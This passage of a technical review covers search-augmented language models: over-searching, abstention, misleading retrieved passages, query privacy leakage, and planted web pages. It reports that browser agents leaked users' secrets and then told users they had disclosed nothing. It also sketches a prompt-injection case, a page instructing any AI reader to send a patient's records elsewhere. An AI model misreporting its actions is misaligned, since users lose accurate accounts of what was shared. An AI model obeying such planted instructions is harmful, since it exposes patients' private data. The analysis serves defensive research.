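In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. They paired unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and topic, so that a model couldn't recognise them by their style. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which rests on a false premise, is paired with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Each model answered the questions without search and then with up to ten searches of a recent copy of Wikipedia.

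With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%, which are relative changes. The absolute changes are 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

One small model accounts for much of the loss. Hermes3-3B abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and on only 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. (The published average of 54.7% also seems to be a little high, since the nine models' own scores average 53.6%.)

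Leaving out Hermes also changes which questions cause the trouble:

| Kind of question | No search, all nine | With search, all nine | Change without Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 65.0% | 60.4% | +0.4 points |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | −3.8 points |
| Missing details | 27.7% | 22.0% | −4.0 points |

Search harmed these eight models on questions that closely resemble an answerable one, but not on questions that nobody can answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. For example, a search for the capital of Georgia finds pages about Tbilisi, and a model that reads them may not ask whether the user meant the American state.

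The small drop on Wikipedia probably understates the effect of a real search engine. Xie and colleagues repeated the test with live web search on six models, not including Hermes. These six correctly abstained on 52.5% of the unanswerable questions without search, 50.2% with Wikipedia, and 46.5% with the web. Their accuracy on the answerable questions was highest with the web, at 72.3%.

Another language model graded all the replies. It agreed with a human about whether the model had abstained on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions, so its error rate of 16% is larger than the changes in the table. But it graded replies with and without search in the same way, so many of its errors should cancel out when the two are compared.

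GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question when it had answered several answerable ones earlier in the conversation. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly.

### Tokens per correct response

To measure what searching costs, Xie and colleagues introduced tokens per correctness, the total cost of a set of responses divided by the number of correct ones. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. If a model writes $g$ tokens, reads $x$ tokens and searches $s$ times, the response costs

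$$g+0.25\,x+500\,s.$$

Suppose a model reads 400 tokens and writes 200 for each question. Each response costs 300, and if 55 out of 100 are correct, the cost per correct response is 30,000 / 55, or about 545. A search that adds 2,000 tokens raises the cost of each response to 1,300. If 60 out of 100 are now correct, the cost per correct response is about 2,167. In the experiment, the average cost per correct response over the nine models doubled from 382 to 765.

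The charge of 500 tokens per search appears to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices a search costs as much as 8,333 tokens. A charge of 500 would be right for a model that costs $10 per million tokens. For the model whose prices they used, the measure greatly understates the cost of searching.

A rising cost per correct response also doesn't prove that a model searches too much. In the invented example, the five extra correct responses used 100,000 tokens, or one dollar's worth at 10 dollars per million. That may be worth paying for medical advice but not for pub trivia. The measure also counts a wrong answer to an answerable question the same as an abstention, although the wrong answer usually does more harm.

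The returns from additional searches diminish quickly. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The last column is the share of questions the model handled correctly, with answerable and unanswerable questions weighted equally.

| Maximum searches | Tokens per correct response | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 722 | 57.4% |
| 1 | 3,527 | 59.9% |
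| 3 | 4,661 | 60.9% |
| 9 | 7,490 | 60.8% |
| 19 | 9,120 | 60.1% |

Beyond three searches, the cost nearly doubled and the share of correct responses fell slightly. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19. (In the main comparison, o4-mini has a cost of only 1,020 with up to ten searches, so the costs in the two tests don't seem to be comparable.)

Xie and colleagues ran a more direct test, using only questions that a model had handled correctly. They cut off the model's series of searches at each point to find the fewest searches that would still have led to a correct response. Six models had searched 0.62 times per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. But the test relies on hindsight, so it counts a search as unnecessary if the model would have guessed right without it, even if the model had good reason to check.

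### Evidence that there is no answer

Web pages mostly record what people know and rarely mention that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support some answer and those that indicated that there was none. The six models tested correctly abstained on 16% to 20% of the questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

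Part of this difference may come from the questions. If a question is well documented as impossible, it is probably also easier to recognise as impossible without reading anything. Xie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the documents by adding ten artificial documents for each question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. This raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the search often ranked the new documents too low, or that other results outnumbered them.

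Instructions worked better. The table shows the averages for the six models, all with search.

| Method | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Showing it examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Asking it first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
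| Adding artificial documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Each of the three instructions raised correct abstention by at least 10 points, reduced accuracy by less than 2 points, and lowered the cost. That is a good trade if unanswerable questions are at all common. But even with the best instruction, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The comparison also didn't include the same instructions without search, which might have improved abstention just as much, so it doesn't show how much of the harm from searching the instructions can undo.

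### Whether the results are enough to answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The questions all had answers, so a model should abstain less when it finds them. But the models often gave wrong answers when the text did not settle the question.

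Joren and colleagues defined sufficient context to separate the two situations. A text is sufficient context for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Incomplete or contradictory text is insufficient, so the conflicting pages about the two drugs would not qualify.

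The definition doesn't require the answer to be right, so sufficiency can be checked while the model is in use, when nobody has the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

The leading models gave the right answer in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient, so abstaining in every such case would discard those right answers. Sometimes the models already knew the answer or could fill in a missing step from memory, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers and they guessed correctly. Even with sufficient context, models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

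Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. Let $s$ be 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and let $p$ be the confidence that the model reports. A logistic regression, fitted to labelled examples, estimates the chance that the answer is right as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 p+\beta_2 s)}},$$

and the model abstains if this is below a chosen threshold. Because $s$ has only two values, the rule amounts to two confidence thresholds that differ by $\beta_2/\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ is 10 and $\beta_2$ is 2, for instance, the model might need a confidence of 0.75 with sufficient context and 0.95 without it. The drug assistant that reports 0.90 after reading conflicting pages would then abstain, as it should.

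On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from several articles, adding the sufficiency label raised Gemma 27B's accuracy by more than 10 points when the model answered only its safest cases. It raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5 points when that model answered about 70% of the questions. On another set, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the label had zero weight in the regression. The label helps only if it separates right from wrong answers better than the model's confidence does.

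Joren and colleagues also retrained models on examples where the correct reply was "I don't know". The retrained models were often more accurate, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Passages that support a wrong answer

A text can meet the definition of sufficient context and still be false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested such texts on three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. For example, for the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan took a passage that correctly names Tami Lynn and changed only the name, to Anne Archer. The models saw the altered passage with four related ones that did not contain the answer. In two other conditions, they saw five passages without the answer or five that included it.

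When the evidence was missing, models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered at most 1% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6%. Asking them to reason step by step about whether the evidence was sufficient lowered this only to 37.8%. Of all the answers the models gave under five methods after reading an altered passage, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right.

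This is a hard test because none of the passages contradicts the false one, so a model that doesn't already know the singer has little reason to doubt it. Even a careful human might accept it. Real search results may include pages that expose the error, and larger models know more facts to check against. The experiment still shows the limit of the instruction, because a model can follow it correctly by checking that the text contains an answer, without checking whether the answer is true.

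Setiawan then tried two checks against the model's own memory. In both, the model also answers the question without any passages. If it abstains on this second attempt or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the check keeps the answer based on the passages. Otherwise, the first check makes the model abstain if its two answers differ. The second makes it abstain if a separate model finds a passage that contradicts the answer from memory.

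| Method | Answered despite a false passage | Abstained on questions it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% |
| Comparing the two answers | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Looking for a contradicting passage | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages with the plain instruction, so the 0% is true by definition. Both checks prevented most of the answers to questions on which the model was misled, but the first check also lost half of the good answers. One reason is that the first check requires nearly identical wording. A more basic problem is that it makes the model abstain whenever a passage contradicts one of the model's confident beliefs, and correcting such beliefs is one of the main reasons to search.

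The checks also fail if the model's memory contains the same mistake as the passage. Setiawan presents them as ways to diagnose the problem. He also suggests comparing several passages or running a second, independent search. A second search would supply evidence from outside the model, but it may return copies of the same false claim.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the next step

A model may also be overconfident after a search because it can no longer see its earlier uncertainty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe systems in which one component writes a query, another retrieves the pages and a third writes the answer. Each component passes on its result but usually not its confidence in that result.

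In their example, a component chooses among three queries. In one case, it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropy of the choice is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The component sends the first query both times, so the next component receives exactly the same text, with no information about this difference in uncertainty.

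Suppose the drug assistant's query-writing component assigns only a 60% probability to an unfamiliar brand name meaning ibuprofen. It searches for the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, and the pages clearly advise against combining them. The answering component receives a precise query and consistent pages, and outputs a confidence of 0.98. Suppose also that the same advice is right only 30% of the time if the brand is a different drug. The confidence should then be 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.71, which is low enough that the assistant should abstain. A check for sufficient context that uses only the query and the pages wouldn't help, because the pages fully answer the query.

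Shi and colleagues propose passing on some of the earlier component's internal activations along with its result. They accept that a confidence score or a written explanation may often be enough, but argue that a single number doesn't show whether the doubt is about the query, the sources or the reasoning. In the drug example, a note that the brand name was a guess would be more useful than a score, because the assistant could then ask the patient what is in the tablets.

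Their experiment is a modest first test. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, search the web and answer each question 20 times, and labelled a question uncertain if the semantic entropy of the answers was high. They then used a second predictor to recover these labels from different kinds of information. It did best with the model's internal activations, and less well with the answer alone, the answer and a score, or the answer and a written description of the doubt. This shows that the activations contain information about how much the answers vary, but not that a system using them would give fewer wrong answers.

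Developers who combine commercial models usually can't pass activations between them, so for now they would have to pass on the doubt as text or a number.

### Fewer errors despite worse abstention

Search looks much better in other results. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, an automatic judge picks out individual claims, looks up the cited sources and counts a claim as an error if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, it counts responses that contain an invented package, an invented function or a similar mistake.

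| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered that of GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode by more than a quarter. Errors fell most in research and medicine. But with search, Claude made more errors in programming, and GPT-5.2 made slightly more in law. Newer models have replaced both.

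The error rates count a claim as wrong if the cited source does not support it, even if the claim is true. Without search, a model has to cite from memory, so some of the improvement with search comes from better citations. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search. Its total error rate with search was 29.6%, so in the other 22.6% of claims the reference was correct but did not support what Claude had written, which a user would miss by checking only that the source exists. These errors made up about three quarters of the total with search, compared with just over half without it.

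*HalluHard* barely measures abstention, because a reply of "I don't know" contains no claims for the judge to check. Such a reply affects the error rate only by leaving fewer claims to sample. A model could therefore lower its error rate on the benchmark and still answer more questions that it should have declined.

Fan and colleagues tested abstention separately with 350 short questions. Models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items, unlike invented ones, leave enough traces in the training data to make a guess seem worthwhile. Search should be most useful for the obscure items, since there is information about them to find.

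Fewer errors and worse abstention can occur together because search affects answerable and unanswerable questions differently. Take an invented set of 100 questions, of which 80 have an answer and 20 don't:

| | No search | Search on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 45 | 66 |
| Answerable, wrong | 25 | 12 |
| Answerable, abstained | 10 | 2 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 12 | 9 |
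| Unanswerable, answered | 8 | 11 |
| All wrong answers | 33 | 23 |

Search reduces the number of wrong answers from 33 to 23, but it also reduces the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable questions from 60% to 45%. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each abstention a loss of 0.25, the total loss is 38.5 without search and 35.75 with it, including 10 for search fees. Searching on every question is therefore better than never searching.

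The model could lower its loss further, to 33.5, by searching on every question but abstaining on the unanswerable ones as often as it did before. If it also recognised those 20 questions in advance and didn't search on them, it would save 2 in fees and its loss would be 31.5.

The comparison also depends on how many questions have no answer. With the same rates and losses, searching for every question stops being worthwhile once about 29% of them are unanswerable. Half the questions in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues are unanswerable, but those questions came from existing test sets rather than search logs, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real users ask such questions. Most of the questions in *HalluHard* come from legal sources, published papers and medical guidelines, so nearly all of them should have an answer.

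## What search queries reveal

A search can do harm before any results come back, because other people may see the query. When the assistant sends "warfarin ibuprofen interaction", the search provider receives those words, and a proxy server, logging service or browser extension may also record them. Anyone who sees them can infer that someone takes a blood thinner and probably has pain. If the assistant has read the patient's medical file, its query may also include details the patient never typed.

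The fact that a selective model searches is also informative. With a good query, searching has an expected loss of 0.14, so the assistant searches only when its confidence is below 0.86. An observer who knows this rule can infer from any query that the assistant's confidence was below that threshold. From a long log, the observer could learn which drugs the assistant knows poorly. That might help a competitor or someone deciding where to plant false pages.

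If the disclosure counts as a loss of 0.03, the expected loss from a well-worded search rises from 0.14 to 0.17. Answering the pair at 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.15, so the assistant should now answer without searching.

### Why a fixed fee cannot cover disclosure

Adding 0.03 to the fee and keeping the old rule works only if every query discloses equally much. Suppose 90% of queries disclose nothing that matters and the other 10% name an HIV drug, with a disclosure cost of 0.30, so that the average is 0.03. An assistant that adds this average to every fee will answer the pair at 0.85 by itself even when the query is harmless and searching would cost only 0.14. It will search for a pair at 0.60 that includes an HIV drug, because it estimates the cost of searching at 0.17, below the 0.25 for leaving the question open. The true cost is 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.44.

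The cost also depends on what the observer already knows. Let $h$ be the earlier queries that the observer can connect to the same person, and $d(u\mid h)$ the extra harm from adding query $u$ to them. In the notation used before, searching with $u$ has an expected loss of

$$c+e(x,u)+d(u\mid h).$$

Suppose that in a town of 20,000 adults, one in 100 takes warfarin and one in 200 drives a bus. A query about warfarin fits 200 people, and a query about medical rules for bus drivers fits 100. If the two traits are independent, only one person fits both. Suppose also that the penalty for disclosure is zero while dozens of people fit and 0.30 once only one does. Either query alone then has no penalty, but whichever is sent second has a penalty of 0.30. This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal a secret when combined.

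Chow's rule fails here because it treats each case separately. Suppose searching on the warfarin question reduces expected loss by 0.01 compared with answering from memory, and searching on the bus question alone would reduce it by 0.20. An assistant that takes the questions in order sends the first query because it appears to involve no privacy loss. The second query would now add 0.30 in privacy loss, so the assistant answers that question from memory, and the total reduction is 0.01. Answering the first question from memory and searching only on the second would have achieved a reduction of 0.20, but the assistant would have to anticipate later questions to choose this.

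### Queries that give away company files

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured the mosaic effect in search agents. It used 1,001 tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions in which each answer supplies a detail for the next question. In 790 of the chains, some questions are about a company's internal files and others are about web pages. In one chain, the agent finds in the files that online traffic at a company called Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020, and then needs a web page that mentions 15%. An observer who sees two queries about the company's traffic, followed by one containing "15%", can guess the growth rate.

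The observer in the experiment was another language model, which saw only the agent's web queries, in order. Gurung and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage. Intent leakage means the observer can guess what the agent is researching. Answer leakage means it can answer a question about the private files. Full-information leakage means it can state a true private fact without being asked a question. Across six open models, intent leaked in 25% to 54% of the tasks, answers in 6% to 22%, and full information in 2% to 15%.

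The table uses a broader measure, which counts a task as leaking if the observer gets any private answer or fact even partly right. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question in the chain correctly. The privacy prompt warned the agent that its web queries might leak local information.

| Model | Solved | Solved, privacy prompt | Leaked | Leaked, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
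| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 50.1% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 51.6% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 60.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

The prompt nearly stopped the leakage from Gemma and had no effect on StepFun. Where it helped, it seems to have worked mainly by making the agents search the web less often, and their remaining queries revealed no less than before. Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so an agent doesn't have to leak to succeed.

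Some of the leaking queries could never have found the answer. In one chain, the first question is when a company called MediConn introduced strict password rules, and only the company's own files contain that date. The untrained Qwen3-4B searched the web for it, with the company's name in the query. This over-searching exposed private information and also incurred the search fee.

### Training an agent to ask discreetly

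Rewarding an agent only for success made the leakage worse. When Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to find and select the right documents, it solved 59.3% of the tasks instead of 48.7%, but leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent almost twice as many web queries, 7.4 per task instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to draw on.

They then added a penalty for leaking. A second model, trained on the observer's past verdicts, estimates the probability $P$ that a set of queries leaks. For each new batch of queries $w$, sent after recent queries $W$, the training computes two costs:

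$$c_{\text{direct}}=\max(0,\,P(w)-0.5),$$
$$c_{\text{mosaic}}=\max\big(0,\,P(W\cup w)-\max(P(W),\,0.5)\big).$$

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. If the earlier queries have a leak probability of 0.4, the new batch 0.3, and all of them together 0.8, the direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.3. The mosaic cost is a practical version of $d(u\mid h)$, since it penalizes a batch for what it adds to the queries already sent. Once the earlier queries have revealed the secret, another revealing batch adds nothing, so the direct cost is needed to cover that case. Leakage fell to 15.1% with only the direct cost, 14.5% with only a version of the mosaic cost, and 6.5% with both.

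The model trained with both costs solved 58.1% of the tasks, nearly as many as the one trained for success alone. It sent 5.1 web queries per task, more than the untrained model, but a smaller share of them named the company (16.8%, down from 42.9%) or contained a percentage (5.3%, down from 17.3%). It also searched the local files more often.

The privacy training hides private facts much better than it hides the subject of the research. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over as observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, it found leakage in 52.0% of them before the training and 14.3% after. But it could still identify what the agent was researching in 75.7% of the tasks after the training, down from 96.3%. The subject itself may be sensitive, for example when a company is quietly considering a takeover.

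Among two other small models, leakage fell from 25.9% to 9.0% for OLMo-3-7B but rose from 0.7% to 3.7% for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's leakage rose because the untrained version almost never searched the web and solved only 7.4% of the tasks.

These rates come from a test designed to provoke leaks. Gurung and colleagues kept a web question only if a model writing queries for it put the private detail in at least one of them. The observer also saw every query from one task, with no other users' queries mixed in, which Gurung and colleagues describe as close to a worst case. In other respects, a real observer has more information. A search provider may see months of queries from the same company, and it can compare them with news reports and public accounts, which don't exist for the benchmark's three invented companies. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models and training methods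 than for predicting how much private information a real company would reveal.

### What an agent's choices disclose

Even if an agent's search queries reveal nothing about the user, the links it clicks can. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. In each of 100 tasks, the agent learns something about the user on one website and then completes a step on another. It is instructed not to tell any website about the user's accounts or personal details. For example, it reads that the user is an officer of a trade union, and later registers the user for a community event. The form lets it register the user through the union, through one of several other organisations, or without an organisation.

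Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They picked a given option only 1.2% of the time when the secret was a different one, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Agents that had not visited the first website chose the neutral option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for agents that had visited it.

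Part of this may be a reasonable reading of the request, since a user who asks for resources relevant to them may want the collection for their own profession, even though the general one would do. The agents' reports are harder to excuse, because in 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. In other sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the secret, but still shared it 56.7% of the time.

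Agents rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider, but often revealed an occupation or subscription level. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that agents fail to recognise that a choice can disclose a secret. They also found that agents leaked much more when the first task required them to use the secret, apparently because they then wrote it in their notes. Once the secret was in the notes, agents leaked it in more than 80% of sessions, whether or not the task had required it. Keeping private facts out of the notes might therefore protect the user better than telling the agent to be discreet. However, the websites were simple mock-ups, and nobody has tested this remedy on them.

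Running the agent on one's own computer doesn't hide its choices either, because an internet provider can usually see which sites a computer contacts, even when it can't read the pages. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such agents visit 70 to 140 sites per request, and that a language model could often reconstruct the gist of the request from the list of sites. For most invented users, the model could also infer 6 to 10 of 32 traits after three sessions and 12 to 14 after seven. Some of these traits are easy to guess, however. The model was right about veteran status 90% of the time, but always guessing "no" would also do well because most people are not veterans.

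### Identifying people from search records

Search providers keep logs of queries, and others may obtain them later. In 2006, the internet company AOL released search records in which numbers replaced users' names. Reporters identified one user, Thelma Arnold, partly from her searches about her neighbourhood.

The European Union now requires Google to share search records with rival search engines, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymise them. Google has to remove user identifiers and exact times. It may share a query only if each name or word in it also occurs in searches by at least 50 signed-in users, and it must drop unusually long queries. At least 1,000 users must have the same combination of language, location and device type.

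Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of records treated this way. The rules check each word separately, so a combination of common words can still be unique. Of 4.87 billion Irish records, 17.9% contained a query that occurred only once. Adding the location, language, device and day made 43.8% of the records unique.

A unique record doesn't necessarily identify anyone, so the researchers tried to find the people. They searched the Spanish records for phrases such as "my name is", had Google's Gemini model rank the 421,314 results by how rare the names were, and checked the top 100 against public sources. They identified about a dozen people, including a woman who had written that she had suffered mistreatment. In a separate search that favoured health-related queries, they identified a man who had asked whether he had anxiety.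 All their experiments of this kind cost less than 50 dollars. They counted someone as identified when exactly one person they found online matched the name and province, so they could occasionally have identified the wrong person. The success rate applies only to the rarest names.

The researchers could also link separate queries, which the Commission had assumed nobody could do once the user identifiers were gone. An Irish postcode identifies a single property, and some people had repeatedly asked for directions from the same home. The researchers found seven trips from one such address over three months and got the owner's name from a company register. All of the roughly 50 unique Icelandic queries in the Irish records for March fell on a single day, so they probably came from one visitor.

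Google had proposed to share only queries that at least 30 people had made, which would have prevented most of these attacks. The Commission rejected the proposal because it would have removed the rare queries that rival search engines need most.

### Removing details and adding decoys

A model that writes its own queries can at least leave out the user's name and address. Gurung and colleagues tested two automatic filters on their agents' queries. One removed the company's name and any names, dates or figures that the agent had seen in the private files. The other removed all names, dates and figures, whatever their source.

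| Qwen3-4B | Filter | Solved | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Untrained | Items from private files | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Untrained | All items | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Privacy-aware training | None | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Privacy-aware training | Items from private files | 57.5% | 2.0% |
| Privacy-aware training | All items | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The narrower filter removed two thirds of the untrained model's leakage without reducing the number of tasks solved. The broader one lowered the solve rate by about six points. The drop may be larger on the open web, since the agents searched a fixed collection of pages, where a vague query is more likely to find the right page. Filters also miss items in unusual formats. Sánchez and colleagues found private telephone numbers that Google's detector had missed because users typed them in groups of three digits.

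In the drug example, the assistant can remove the patient's name without making the search less useful, but it needs the drug names because the question is about those specific drugs. It could replace them with general terms and search for "blood thinner painkiller interaction". If this lowers the loss from disclosure from 0.03 to 0.01 but raises the chance of a wrong answer from 4% to 8%, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.19, which is worse than the 0.17 for the precise query.

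Decoys hide the real query among false ones. TrackMeNot, a browser tool, takes words from news feeds and sends them as random searches. The search engine still answers the real query, so the results are as good as before. But the observer still receives that query too, and machine learning can often pick it out, as *Words Blending Boxes. Obfuscating Queries in Information Retrieval using Differential Privacy* (2024) points out. That paper argues for substitute queries instead, which find less relevant pages because the original is never sent. *Distortion Search* (Mivule and Hopkinson, 2025) mixes real and false words in one query, such as "Honda, 2014, Barack Obama", which also makes the results less relevant.

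Jeong and colleagues had their agent research a decoy request alongside each real one. This lowered the match between the real request and the observer's reconstruction from 0.415 to 0.190, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five decoys lowered it only slightly further, to 0.175, and required six research runs for one answer.

Visiting fewer sites was a better trade-off. With a tenth of the usual sites, the match fell to 0.225, but a language model's rating of the final report stayed at 8.5. The report got clearly worse only at 2% of the sites, where the rating fell to 7.7 and the match to 0.095.

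### Searching without showing the query

The surest protection is to search a local copy of the documents, so that no query leaves the computer. But the copy may be incomplete or out of date. This can matter little for general knowledge, since the models that Xie and colleagues tested were almost as accurate with a copy of Wikipedia as with the live web. A local copy doesn't help with facts that have changed since its last update. A hospital could keep a database of drug interactions and update it every week, and would then need the web only for very new drugs.

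Private information retrieval lets a client fetch a document from a server without revealing which one. In the simplest version, two servers hold the same documents and don't share the requests they receive. To get document 3, the client picks a random set, say documents 1 and 4, and asks the first server for their sum, treating each document as a long number. It asks the second server for the sum of documents 1, 3 and 4. The difference is document 3. (If the random set already includes document 3, the client leaves it out of the second request.) Each server receives only a random set, which would have been just as likely if the client had wanted a different document.

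Search is harder than fetching because the client doesn't know in advance which document it needs. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a single server and a public collection. The client privately looks up its search terms in an index, gets a list of candidates, and ranks them by meaning on its own computer. In tests on 8.8 million short passages, each query scored 1 if the right passage came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, with 0 if it was not in the top ten. The more accurate version of PILLAR averaged 0.318, compared with 0.266 for PACMANN, the best earlier private system. A non-private search using PACMANN's method of comparing meanings scores about 0.31. The faster version of PILLAR took as little as a tenth of a second per query.

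On a collection of this size, privacy therefore reduces search quality only slightly, although an ordinary search engine that also combined search terms with meaning would probably score higher than 0.31. Older designs lost much more quality. In a test on 5,000 documents, *PIR-RAG* (2025) reports a search quality of 0.51 out of 1 for a system modelled on Tiptoe, an early private search engine, and 0.90 for one that works like PACMANN.

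The web is far larger than any of these collections. According to *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), a PACMANN client for 100 million documents must download 59.6 gigabytes before its first search and exchange another 399 megabytes after every query. Tiptoe can handle a collection as large as the web with 45 servers, but its results are much worse than an ordinary search engine's. The search provider also has to run the special protocol, and if the assistant then opens a page in the usual way, the website's operator learns of the visit.

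Even perfect private retrieval doesn't hide when the assistant searches, so an observer can still tell that it was unsure. To hide this, the assistant would also have to search in some cases where it is sure, and each of those searches would incur the 0.10 fee. If most of that fee represents delay, the assistant can avoid most of it on these extra searches by answering without waiting for the results.

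## What search results can do to the model

The last classical assumption, that a reply cannot harm the asker, fails even when mistakes are honest, because they can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Web pages can do harm in three other ways. Someone may publish a false page for the assistant to find. A page may contain instructions addressed to the model. Or a page may be accurate but lead the model to pass on something dangerous that it would not have written by itself.

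In the drug example, a supplement seller might publish a false claim that a product is safe to take with warfarin. A web page might contain instructions for any AI model that reads it to send the patient's records elsewhere. A user who wants to hurt someone might find correct facts about overdoses on a toxicology page.

### Errors that someone chooses

Let $\eta$ be the chance that a search returns a planted page and the assistant acts on it, and let $D$ be the damage when this happens. Leaving aside the cost of disclosure, the expected loss from searching with query $u$ is

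$$c+e(x,u)+\eta D.$$

With a good query, the first two terms add up to 0.14. If $\eta$ is 1% and the damage is 5, the last term adds 0.05, so searching has an expected loss of 0.19. The assistant should then answer the pair at 0.85 without searching, for an expected loss of 0.15. It should still search for the pair at 0.60, because the expected loss would be 0.40 for answering and 0.25 for abstaining. For the pair at 0.85, searching is worthwhile only if $\eta$ is below 0.2%.

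The damage can exceed 1, the loss from a wrong answer, because an assistant that can send messages or run programs can do worse things than answer wrongly.

An adversary can also choose which questions get harmful pages. Suppose the assistant searches on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, and the search engine would return a harmful page for 100 of the 10,000, or 1%. If those 100 are random, the assistant searches on about 10 of them, and the harmful pages add 0.05 to the average loss per search. If an adversary places all 100 among the questions the assistant searches on, the rate over all questions is still 1%, but one search in ten returns a harmful page, which adds 0.50 to the average loss per search. Abstaining on all 1,000 questions would then give a lower loss than searching.

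If harmful pages cover a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions and the assistant searches on a share $s$, an adversary can raise the share of searches that return harmful pages to $\varepsilon/s$, or to 100% if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $s$. A better assistant searches less, so the same number of planted pages can affect a larger share of its searches. The adversary has to know which questions the assistant searches on, but a log of past queries would help.

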